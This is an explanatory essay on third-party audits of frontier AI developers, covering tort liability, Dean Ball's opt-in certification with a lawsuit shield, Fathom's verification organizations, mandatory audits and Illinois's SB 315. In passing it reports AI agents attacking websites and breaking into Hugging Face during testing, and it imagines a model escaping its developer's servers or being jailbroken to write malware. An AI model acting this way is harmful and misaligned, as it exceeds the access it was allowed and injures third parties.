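# Third-party audits of AI developers: opt-in schemes, mandates and protection from liability

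## What an AI audit is and how liability law treats it

In an AI audit, an outside body assesses a developer's systems or practices against stated criteria, with access to information that the public does not have. The developers are mostly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Private firms and non-profits do the auditing, usually under contract with the company they examine.

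Governments have started to pass laws on AI audits. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. One sets standards for independent verification organizations, which are private auditors that a government has designated as qualified to assess AI risks. The other creates a registry of evaluators. A group of experts will advise Newsom in November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. People who agree that outside scrutiny is useful disagree about how to get it. Some would shield audited developers from lawsuits, some would make audits compulsory, and others would rely on the courts or on developers' own judgment.

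### Audits, evaluations, certificates and accreditation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) supplies most of the vocabulary. To verify is to confirm whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used to train a model. To evaluate is to measure or describe the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it. An audit, which can include both, is a systematic examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to assure others that the organization's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence each gives.

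A research group that runs hacking challenges on a public chatbot and publishes the score has done an evaluation. An auditor would also check whether the tested version matches the one on sale, whether the company ran other tests and didn't disclose the bad results, and who approved the release. Brundage and colleagues insist on examining the whole organization because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Jefferson Public Radio describes such a case in 2026, when AI agents attacked business and government websites while their makers were still testing how well they could hack.

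A certificate is a formal statement that the developer met a set of requirements. Many audits end in a report of findings without one. Accreditation concerns the auditor: a recognized body vouches that the auditor is competent and independent. Licensing is stricter, since it bars anyone without official approval from doing the work. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation program for auditors and, above it, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Both of California's September laws concern auditors, and rules of that kind do not ensure that any developer is audited.

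### Two design questions

Any audit scheme must specify what the auditor checks. In a claims audit, the auditor tests whether a developer's statements about its safety are true, including those in its safety framework, the published account of how it identifies and limits severe risks from its models. A developer that promises little can pass such an audit easily. In a standards audit, the auditor tests whether the developer meets requirements set by someone else, usually a government, so passing means little if those requirements are weak.

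A developer may submit to an audit by choice, for a reward, or because the law requires it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that opt in from certain lawsuits. Early versions of California's SB 813 offered a similar trade. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite bills in Illinois and New York that would require frontier companies to publish safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a mandate. The table puts free choice and reward in one column because a developer can turn down a reward.

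| | The developer may refuse | The law requires it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims audit** | Verification of developers' safety claims, as Brundage and colleagues propose | The Illinois and New York bills that Bommasani and colleagues describe |
| **Standards audit** | Certification in return for protection from lawsuits, as in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* | The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress on testing, which Jefferson Public Radio reports |

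Some examples do not fit the table exactly. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare practices with outside standards, so their proposal partly belongs in the lower row. The Frontier Act would put testing requirements into federal law, but testing alone is an evaluation as defined above, so the bill is at best a partial example of a mandatory standards audit.

### Negligence, strict liability and the injured third party

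Protection from lawsuits is a reward only if developers risk being sued. Suppose a customer gets around a model's safeguards and has it write malicious software. He releases it, a hospital's systems fail, and a patient suffers a lasting injury. She has no contract with the developer and has never used its product. She can still sue the developer under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which does not require a prior relationship between the two sides, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains. She has reason to do so because the developer can pay for the harm and the customer probably cannot.

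Her most likely claim is negligence. She must show that the developer owed her a duty, that it breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

Developers' duty of care is already contested. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says that developers owe a duty of care to their customers and "may" owe one to third parties. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That argument is harder to make when the company had notice of the danger. In a California complaint reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*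 (2026), a woman alleges that OpenAI's automated safety system shut down her stalker's account, that an employee restored it the next day, and that the company did nothing after she wrote to warn it. These are allegations, but facts like these could distinguish one misuse case from another.

Breach depends on the standard of care, the level of caution that the court requires. A common test compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the expected harm it would prevent, which is the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. If B is less than PL, a reasonable developer takes the precaution. In an invented example, monitoring for malicious use costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million hospital attack by one percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million a year, so going without the monitoring is careless. Few real figures of this sort exist for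 frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues describe the standards of care for deploying it as unsettled. They argue that an audit can help by putting on record, before anything goes wrong, that a company followed recognized practices.

Causation may be the hardest of the four to prove. The patient has to show that the attack would not have happened, or would have done less damage, had the developer taken care. The developer will reply that a customer who deliberately defeats its safeguards breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts this defense. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?*, John Wihbey, a professor at Northeastern University, says the link between a technology and one person's injury is "not that easy to prove", and doubts that the current suits will remake the industry as the tobacco litigation did. Early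 rulings do not always address causation. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit proceed over a ChatGPT user who murdered his mother and killed himself, but decided only that it did not duplicate a separate suit in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it took reasonable care. Courts usually apply it to abnormally dangerous activities and to many claims about defective products. If a court applied it to the hospital case as an abnormally dangerous activity, the patient would need to prove causation and injury, and a clean audit would not help the developer. *Acting with AI* (2026) says strict or product liability fits best where an AI system works as a bounded tool and a defect in it causes the harm.

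A developer's precautions, and so its audits, also matter in many product liability cases, even though that liability is called strict. When the complaint is about a product's design, courts commonly ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost. *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (Geistfeld, 2014) treats that test as a form of reasonable care.

### What compliance proves without any special statute

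If the developer in the hospital case had passed an audit, it could cite that in its defense. American judges have long heard two similar arguments, that the defendant followed regulations and that it followed common practice in its industry. They ordinarily treat both as relevant to whether the defendant took reasonable care, but not as conclusive.

The leading authority on custom is a shipping case, reproduced in full in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Radio forecasts had predicted worsening winds, and four other tows had taken shelter. The masters of these two tugs did not hear the forecasts because their radios, which they owned personally, did not work. Although only one line supplied its tugs with radios, Judge Learned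 Hand held the tugs liable. He reasoned that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

Hand went further there than the facts required. He noted that the trade had no settled custom about receivers, since some tugs carried them and others did not, and said that in that situation the careful ones were right. This narrower point may matter more for AI, because if several frontier developers accept outside audits and one refuses, a plaintiff can argue that the refusal is a sign of carelessness.

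The Restatement (Third) of Torts is a summary of American law that courts often follow, although it does not bind them. Under the Restatement, compliance with custom is evidence that a defendant was not negligent but "does not preclude a finding of negligence", as quoted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*. Departure from custom is evidence of negligence but does not require that finding, according to teaching slides by Pope. Medicine is the exception, because professional custom sets the standard of care for doctors. If courts treated AI developers the same way, an audit against industry practice would give them much stronger protection from liability.

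Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a defendant who violates a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute aims to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. Obeying the statute, however, does not make a defendant immune from liability. For products, under the Restatement (Third), courts should consider compliance with a safety statute or regulation when they decide whether a product is defective, but compliance does not rule out a defect as a matter of law. Geistfeld traces the general rule to an 1892 railroad-crossing case, in which the Supreme Court said that neither legislators nor commissioners could fix in advance what ordinary care would require in every accident. Under New Mexico's model jury instruction on NMOneSource, compliance "is evidence of ordinary care, but it is not conclusive".

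Geistfeld explains that most safety rules set a minimum. Let PL₁ be the expected harm from one risk and PL₂ the expected harm from another. A regulation that addresses only the first risk establishes that a precaution costing B₁ is justified because B₁ < PL₁. The developer's duty covers both risks, so a court can still require a costlier precaution, B₂, wherever B₂ < PL₁ + PL₂. For example, a developer might fully comply with a standard on biological weapons, but the hospital patient could fairly answer that the standard did not cover malicious software. Geistfeld adds that compliance can be a complete defense where regulators have considered the whole safety question and the accident has no unusual features. An AI audit standard would have to be very thorough to qualify for that treatment, and one that no legislature has adopted would probably count as industry custom.

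A minority of states give compliance even less weight. In December 2023 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of compliance evidence from product liability trials (Mundy, 2023). Wittlin notes in *Evidence of Compliance* that other states also exclude it.

Audit findings can also help the plaintiff. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) predicts that courts will consider developers' actual practices, including those that audits reveal, when deciding whether a developer met its duty of care. An audit report that warned of weak monitoring a year before the hospital attack would be strong evidence for the patient.

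### Legal protections, from strongest to weakest

A legislature can give an audit more weight than the common law does. The protections below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, as they would apply if the hospital patient sued for negligence.

| Protection | Effect | What the patient must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| **Immunity or safe harbor** | Bars the claim; a safe harbor does so only if the developer meets stated conditions | That her claim falls outside the shield or that the developer broke its conditions, and then duty, breach, causation and injury |
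| **Affirmative defense** | Defeats the claim if the developer proves a stated fact, such as a valid certificate | All four elements; she must also rebut the developer's proof of that fact |
| **Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care** | Makes the court assume that the developer took care unless she disproves it | All four elements, with enough evidence of carelessness to overcome the presumption |
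| **Cap on damages** | Limits the sum she can collect | All four elements, as in any negligence case |
| **Evidence of care** | Lets the jury weigh the audit with everything else | All four elements, as in any negligence case |

The top two rows overlap because a statute can create a safe harbor by giving the developer an affirmative defense. In practice, they differ in who carries the burden of proof and whether a judge can end the case before the patient's lawyers obtain internal documents.

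The presumption may protect developers less than it appears to. A negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness, so a bare presumption of care adds nothing to her burden. It helps the developer when the statute requires unusually strong evidence to rebut it, or when the jury hears that the law presumes the developer was careful. The cap's place among these protections is also debatable. It doesn't stop the plaintiff from winning, but after an attack that injured thousands of people, a low cap could save a developer more money than a presumption would.

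A protection's scope can matter as much as its form. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a safe harbor that fully blocks tort claims, but only those over users' misuse of a model. It would block the patient's suit because a customer launched the attack. If the model had instead escaped from the developer's servers and attacked the same hospital, she could still sue. The safe harbor also doesn't cover claims under statutes, such as consumer protection laws. The paper offers a weaker but broader alternative, a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims.

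## The case for opt-in certification rewarded with protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, set out this view most fully in his April 2025 paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private oversight of AI. Fathom has turned his idea into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

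Ball wants frontier developers to meet a higher standard of care. He does not trust a government agency to write the technical rules, or juries to work them out case by case. Under his proposal, private bodies would write competing sets of rules. Each developer could pick one and, if it complied, would be protected from certain lawsuits.

### How Ball's scheme would work

A legislature would start by creating a commission to license the private bodies. A federal commission would include officials such as the head of the White House science office, along with members appointed by Congress and the president. A state commission might include the attorney general and the leaders of the state's public research universities. Applicants would need technical and legal credibility and independence from the industry, and the commission would look mainly at whether they could do the certifying they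 propose. Ball would not give the commission broad power to make rules, because he fears its mission would grow and politicians would interfere.

Each licensed body publishes its own standards for safety and security. A developer chooses a body, which certifies developers that meet its standards and then audits them once a year. Ball deliberately leaves the methods open because he expects AI to produce new ones, such as software agents that monitor a developer continuously. He does list precautions that only a developer can take, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, watching for illicit requests, and hardening a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its safeguards.

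If the developer in the hospital case had a certificate, the injured patient could no longer win by showing that the company failed to take reasonable care over what its customers did. She would have to show that it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, because the certificate would not protect it in those cases. Gross negligence usually means an extreme departure from ordinary care, so a developer whose monitoring was merely substandard would owe her nothing.

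A developer that breaks its certifier's rules can lose its certificate and the legal protection that comes with it. The commission supervises certifiers through periodic audits and license renewals, and can investigate them. If it finds that a certifier was negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations, it can revoke the certifier's license. Every developer under that certifier then loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

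Ball treats the amount of protection as adjustable. A legislature could limit full protection from lawsuits to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that threshold, developers would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. One practical difficulty he notes is that without a lawsuit, somebody else has to estimate the damage.

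An essay version of the proposal in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, goes further than the paper and would protect companies from all tort liability in any state that adopts the scheme. One reader replied that a full exemption went too far, because companies that may have to pay for bad outcomes look for risks that no rulebook lists. Under the paper's narrower protection, companies could still be liable for harms that their customers do not cause.

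### Why it covers companies, and only misuse

Many proposals for regulating frontier AI apply to models above a technical threshold, and Ball expects any such threshold to go out of date. Today's frontier models will soon look ordinary, so a fixed threshold will eventually cover small companies that may not be able to comply. It can also miss models it should cover. Ball's example is reasoning models, which developers make by putting an already trained language model through large-scale reinforcement learning. These were plainly at the frontier, but many earlier thresholds would have missed them. Developers also adjust their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version could soon describe a product that nobody uses.

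A company changes more slowly than its models. If the certificate covers the company, the private body can also examine its security, its research practices and the models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball, likewise want auditors to examine the whole organization. Ball acknowledges that regulating companies directly raises the risk that they will capture their regulator, and he proposes several rival bodies partly to address that risk.

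Ball justifies shielding developers from misuse claims by comparing AI to older infrastructure. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, he says, and a power company is liable for a fire caused by its neglected lines but not for crimes its customers commit with electricity. He thinks AI will similarly underlie most economic and scientific activity. In *Hyperdimensional's How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* he adds that new technologies have often developed with limited exposure to lawsuits, citing COVID vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches.

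AI also makes it hard to apply the old legal test of whether a defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ball argues that because people use intelligence in everything they do, it is hard to name a misdeed that the maker of a human-level AI could *not* have foreseen. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts to sell it. He says nobody would stay in that business if the seller were liable for everything that every drinker did afterwards.

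The analogy has two weaknesses. Ball notes that many of the platform industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, so the public got binding rules in exchange for giving up lawsuits. His scheme would give developers similar protection for following private rules that they chose. A phone company also has little chance of spotting a fraud in progress, whereas Ball lists usage monitoring among the things AI developers should do. He also says it would be unjust to leave AI-enabled crime entirely to the police, and imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day while the developer has no duty to prevent them. He therefore agrees with supporters of liability that developers should take precautions against misuse, but disagrees with them about who should decide which ones.

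The shield doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so the victims of the 2026 attacks that AI agents carried out during their developers' tests could still sue. Ball also wants the protection to match what the certifier checks, so if legislators wanted certifiers to test for algorithmic bias, they would have to add a shield against civil rights claims.

### Why not an agency or the courts?

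Ball doubts that a government regulator would have enough money, adequate tools or the trust of developers, though he grants that the British and American AI safety institutes hired capable people. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has had support from both parties, yet Congress has not given it the funds it needs, and it relies on outdated computer systems. Ball expects a frontier AI agency to suffer the same neglect, while philanthropists are already willing to pay for private bodies. He also thinks developers would share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use it against them.

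Another worry is lobbying, and not only by AI companies. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies stand to lose business to AI. A single powerful agency would give them one place to press for rules such as requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts in the open.

Several private bodies can try different methods at the same time. One body might specialize in start-ups and another in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so the developer cannot monitor their use. If a method works, others can copy it, and lawmakers can eventually make it compulsory. Ball took much of this from a paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He adds that non-profit certifiers could work across state lines, so developers could deal with one set of rules even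 if Congress never acted.

Ball argues that most lawsuits settle or fail before trial, so they create no precedent to guide later developers, and that juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. He also argues that plaintiffs have a reason to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however small its part in the harm. Ball also fears that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back months in its race with China.

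The Hyperdimensional essay argues that liability can discourage developers from disclosing dangers. Suppose a developer finds a very unlikely but disastrous danger that no outside researcher has noticed and that would be expensive to fix. If it publishes the finding, it can no longer tell a court that the harm was unforeseeable, so the law gives it a reason to keep quiet. This seems right, but certification would help only if developers then told their certifiers what they had found, and protection from lawsuits that applies whether or not anyone fixes the danger gives them no strong reason to do so.

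Ball also cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal program that compensates people for vaccine injuries. That comparison supports a compensation fund, but his scheme has none, so the hospital patient could end up with nothing.

Other scholars share some of his doubts about courts but draw a different conclusion. An essay in Lawfare gives tort law an important but secondary role in governing frontier AI. It says regulation by an agency would probably be preferable to lawsuits if only one were available.

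Ball's last argument is that the scheme can be tested without anyone first accepting his reasoning. Developers that prefer the existing law can keep it, and those that join can leave at any time if they give up the shield. He calls this a market test of certification against liability, in which a scheme that is too burdensome will attract no one. But only developers take part in the test, and the people whose claims the shield blocks cannot opt out. High enrollment would show that developers liked the bargain, which might be because the certifiers asked little of them.

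### The laxest certifier

If developers choose their certifier, they may all choose the least demanding one, and other certifiers would have to relax their standards to win business. Ball raises this objection himself, and his main answer is the shared loss of protection.

He explains it with two invented companies that use the same lenient certifier. One of them releases a model with a well-known weakness that it could have fixed, but only by using a lot of computing power. An attacker uses the weakness to steal the data of hundreds of millions of people. State attorneys general investigate and find that the certifier had privately agreed to let the company cut corners. The certifier loses its license, and both companies lose their protection from lawsuits. The innocent company finds a new certifier, but the guilty one struggles to because few certifiers want to take the risk. Knowing this,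 a sensible developer would avoid a certifier with a bad reputation from the start.

The example is easy because secret deals are clearly misconduct. But a certifier could also publish weak standards and enforce them strictly. It would have ignored no violations, and the commission would have licensed it for its technical ability. Ball says certifiers should hold developers to a heightened standard of care, and the commission might decide that very weak standards were negligent. He does not say how weak they would have to be, which leaves this part of the objection unanswered. If the commission sets that threshold, it decides how safe developers must be, which is close to the job Ball wanted to keep away from a government agency.

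As a partial remedy, he suggests that once there is enough data, lawmakers could judge certifiers by results, such as the number of incidents in which certified developers' models injured people or damaged property. That could work for common harms like fraud, but a rare catastrophe might not show up in the figures until it happened.

The penalty has problems of its own. If every large developer used one certifier, revoking its license would expose them all to lawsuits at once, so a commission might hesitate to do it. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct. But if innocent developers could get a new certificate within weeks, the threat of revocation would give them little reason to avoid a lax certifier. Ball also doesn't say whether revocation would reopen claims over harm that occurred while the certificate was valid. If it didn't, the hospital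 patient would gain nothing from it.

Government also has to be able to tell careless certifiers from careful ones. Ball concedes that doubts about whether states could do this are reasonable, and says a federal agency would do it better. To keep certifiers independent, he suggests requiring their staff to sell any shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from their boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. None of these rules addresses the complaint in AI Frontiers that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers.

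### Fathom's version

Fathom's model gives government more say over the standards. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026), government sets outcome-based safety standards, and competing licensed IVOs verify whether AI systems meet them. Companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". An earlier Fathom policy paper specifies that government sets goals and levels of risk, and the IVOs develop the technical criteria for judging whether a company has met them.

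As a hypothetical example, a government might require that a model give an unskilled person no significant help in attacking a hospital's computers. One IVO might check this by hiring professional hackers to try, and another by running thousands of automated tests. They could compete on cost and accuracy, but neither could drop the goal to please a customer. This partly answers the objection about lax certifiers, although an IVO could still choose an easy test for a demanding goal. Fathom presents the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities, but an IVO that writes the technical criteria is doing part of the standard-setter's job.

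Fathom's argument for the model resembles Ball's but blames the industry more. Fathom's *IVOs in Action* argues that governments lack the speed and expertise to govern AI alone, and that major developers often choose, or feel forced, to put speed ahead of safety. It also considers how an IVO might deal with self-harm and teen suicide. The injured person in those cases is often the user, so Fathom is applying the idea well beyond the attacks on third parties that Ball's shield mainly addressed.

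Fathom also puts more weight on the certificate as a mark of quality, and hopes the safest systems will win customers. Ball expects something similar, because developers need a good reputation to sell to banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers.

### How the positions have changed since 2025

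After the 2025 paper, Ball spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours. By early 2026 he was recommending a different kind of audit. California and New York had passed laws requiring large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. His *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026) compares these laws to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors.

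Ball cited a recent dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. Within a day of its release, The Midas Project, an AI safety organization, claimed that OpenAI had broken the California law. Ball declined to say who was right. He was bothered that the two sides were arguing about it on the internet, with no trusted institution to settle the matter.

He proposed that private experts verify whether developers live up to their own public claims about safety and security. This is a claims audit, whereas his 2025 scheme used standards audits. He still expected private bodies to help develop technical standards, but he opposed imposing any yet because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones. He also thought California and New York were probably right to drop audit requirements from early drafts of their laws, because the drafts didn't specify who would do the audits or what qualifications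 the auditors would need.

Ball also changed the reward. In the February essay, he suggests that an insurer could agree to cover some of a developer's legal liability only if the developer passed verification. He does not ask for a shield from lawsuits, and he leaves open whether a statute is needed. This would be much better for the hospital patient than the 2025 plan, because she could still sue, and an insurer could pay her. Ball warns that the industry might capture the verifiers, that their fees might keep new companies out, and that verification might turn into box-checking. He also discloses his interests, including a small stake in an AI insurance start-up.

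Ball's position on which level of government should be in charge is less clear. In the February essay he prefers federal oversight of the verifiers, because the risks are national. By June he was enthusiastic about states experimenting with policy and about the spread of IVOs, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

Events in Washington may have contributed to this. Leicht, a sympathetic critic, had asked in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* how the 2025 proposal would fare once governments treated AI as a security matter. In June 2026 the Trump administration cut off public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* describes this as a licensing system in which even the officials don't know what a company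 must do to get a license. Ball accepts that the danger is real and that the government had to act, but he objects that companies cannot plan around unwritten requirements.

Readers' comments on Ball's proposals from this period, also in Hyperdimensional, suggest that he still favored claims audits. One commenter says he wants auditors to examine how developers govern the use of AI to build better AI. The same commenter says Ball concedes that checking developers against frameworks they wrote themselves is circular, and that he expects standards to converge with experience.

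Ball was due to join OpenAI on July 6, 2026, to lead a new team on frontier AI policy. Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* says the company will have no approval over what he writes in the newsletter. His 2025 proposal came more than a year before the job, but OpenAI is one of the companies that would benefit most from protection against misuse claims, so the job is relevant to how readers weigh his later work on liability.

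Fathom still supports voluntary certification, but its terms and emphasis have changed. It supported an early version of SB 813 that would have created "multi-stakeholder regulatory organizations", private bodies that set standards. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed that version, according to Content Engine's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California*. Fathom now talks about verification organizations, with government setting the outcomes, and "legal clarity" could mean much less than immunity. For example, Connecticut's 2026 AI law creates a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court without giving it full protection, AI Frontiers explains.

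Some of the plans that Fathom welcomes also depart from its model. In June it said that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all part of a convergence on independent verification. Yet the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House a month later, would *require* the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Google wants to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to a separate essay in Lawfare. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for a standards body of that type, funded by industry and supervised by the federal government. If one such body set the rules for everybody, developers could not shop around for a lenient certifier, but they would also lose the chance to try rival approaches, which was the main attraction of private governance for Ball in 2025.

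## The case for mandatory audits

Opt-in certification works only if developers think the reward is worth the trouble, and supporters of mandatory audits expect the most careless developers to decide that it isn't. Most of the people a frontier model could injure have no say in that decision, and a developer that accepts an audit may fall behind rivals that skip it. A law can require audits of all large developers at once.

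### Who would volunteer?

Let b be the value of an audit to a developer, for example in customers' trust, and c its cost to the developer, including expected losses from delay or a bad report. Let h be the harm the audit would prevent to everybody else. The developer volunteers if b > c, but the audit is worth doing if b + h > c, so a voluntary system fails whenever b < c < b + h. Suppose an audit costs a developer $10 million, brings it $4 million in new business and prevents $30 million of expected harm to everybody else. The audit would make society $24 million better off, but the developer would lose $6 million, so it would refuse.

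A developer with weak safeguards has more to fear from an auditor, so its c is higher, and its h is probably higher too. Ball's scheme adds legal protection to b, which would bring in more developers, but some of that added value comes at the expense of people like the hospital patient, who lose claims they would otherwise have had.

A standard argument in economics is that voluntary audits will eventually reach careless developers too. If all the careful developers get audited, customers will assume the worst about the rest, who will eventually have to agree to audits as well. This works best when the customers are the people at risk. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital, however, the patients harmed may not be the developer's customers, and the attacker might prefer a developer with weak safeguards.

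AI safety claims still rest on tests that developers run themselves or on assessors they choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 1405, says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state cannot expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework". Yet neither her law nor SB 813 requires any developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

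One developer with a poor recent record has volunteered for outside audits, which counts against the simplest argument for mandates, that such developers won't volunteer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators in November 2026. Over the summer, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Depending on what each assessment needs, the evaluators get unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers, which is more access than many proposed laws would guarantee. But OpenAI acted under heavy political pressure, and it agreed with each evaluator on what the work would cover. The main audience for the work of one evaluator, Goodfire, is OpenAI's own researchers. No current law would require OpenAI to renew the agreements once the pressure eases.

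Competition gives even developers who are willing to be audited a reason not to volunteer. Suppose an audit delays a new model by a month. If only one company accepts the delay, a rival can launch first and take its customers, but if the law requires both to be audited, neither gains on the other. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin says the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company. Their calls fit this reasoning, since a company that expects scrutiny anyway is better off if its rivals face it too.

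The duty is equal only among companies the law can reach. Wiblin, a podcast host who favors strong state regulation, says California's rules can apply, within limits, to companies that do business there but are headquartered elsewhere. A foreign developer that gives its model away and sells nothing in the state would be harder to reach.

### Illinois's SB 315

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The rest of the law, SB 315, closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under those two disclosure laws, developers report on their own compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit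 as part of a wider move from self-reporting to independent verification.

The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it should cover more of the reasoning models that, in Ball's view, many earlier thresholds would have missed. The Act requires audits only of large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains an equally large model has to publish a basic report on each release but doesn't need an auditor. This partly addresses Ball's worry that a fixed threshold will eventually burden small companies.

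A company must retain an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that breaks a promise in its framework therefore breaks the law, so the auditor judges compliance with the framework as well as the Act. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the developer is following its framework.

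SB 315 lists the subjects a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer. The developer must describe how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. Suppose one company promises that professional hackers will spend two weeks attacking each new model before release, and another promises two days. The auditor would hold each company to its own figure. The audit SB 315 requires is therefore mainly a claims audit, though the list of subjects adds a weak public standard.

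The compulsory audit doesn't cover some of a developer's duties because they appear elsewhere in the Act. These include reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and protecting employees who raise concerns. An auditor could find that a company had an excellent procedure for spotting incidents without having to check whether it reported them on time.

The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. The developer can impose security rules, such as banning copying or requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises. It also chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

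In the report, the auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and recommend ways to improve compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real responsibility for them, describe its own methods and the information it reviewed, and disclose any conflicts of interest. The auditor does not have to give an opinion on whether the developer's models are safe.

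Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may black out trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Act exempts any unredacted report held by officials from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to hold one sometimes. But the audit provisions do not clearly entitle the state to see everything the auditor wrote. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex.

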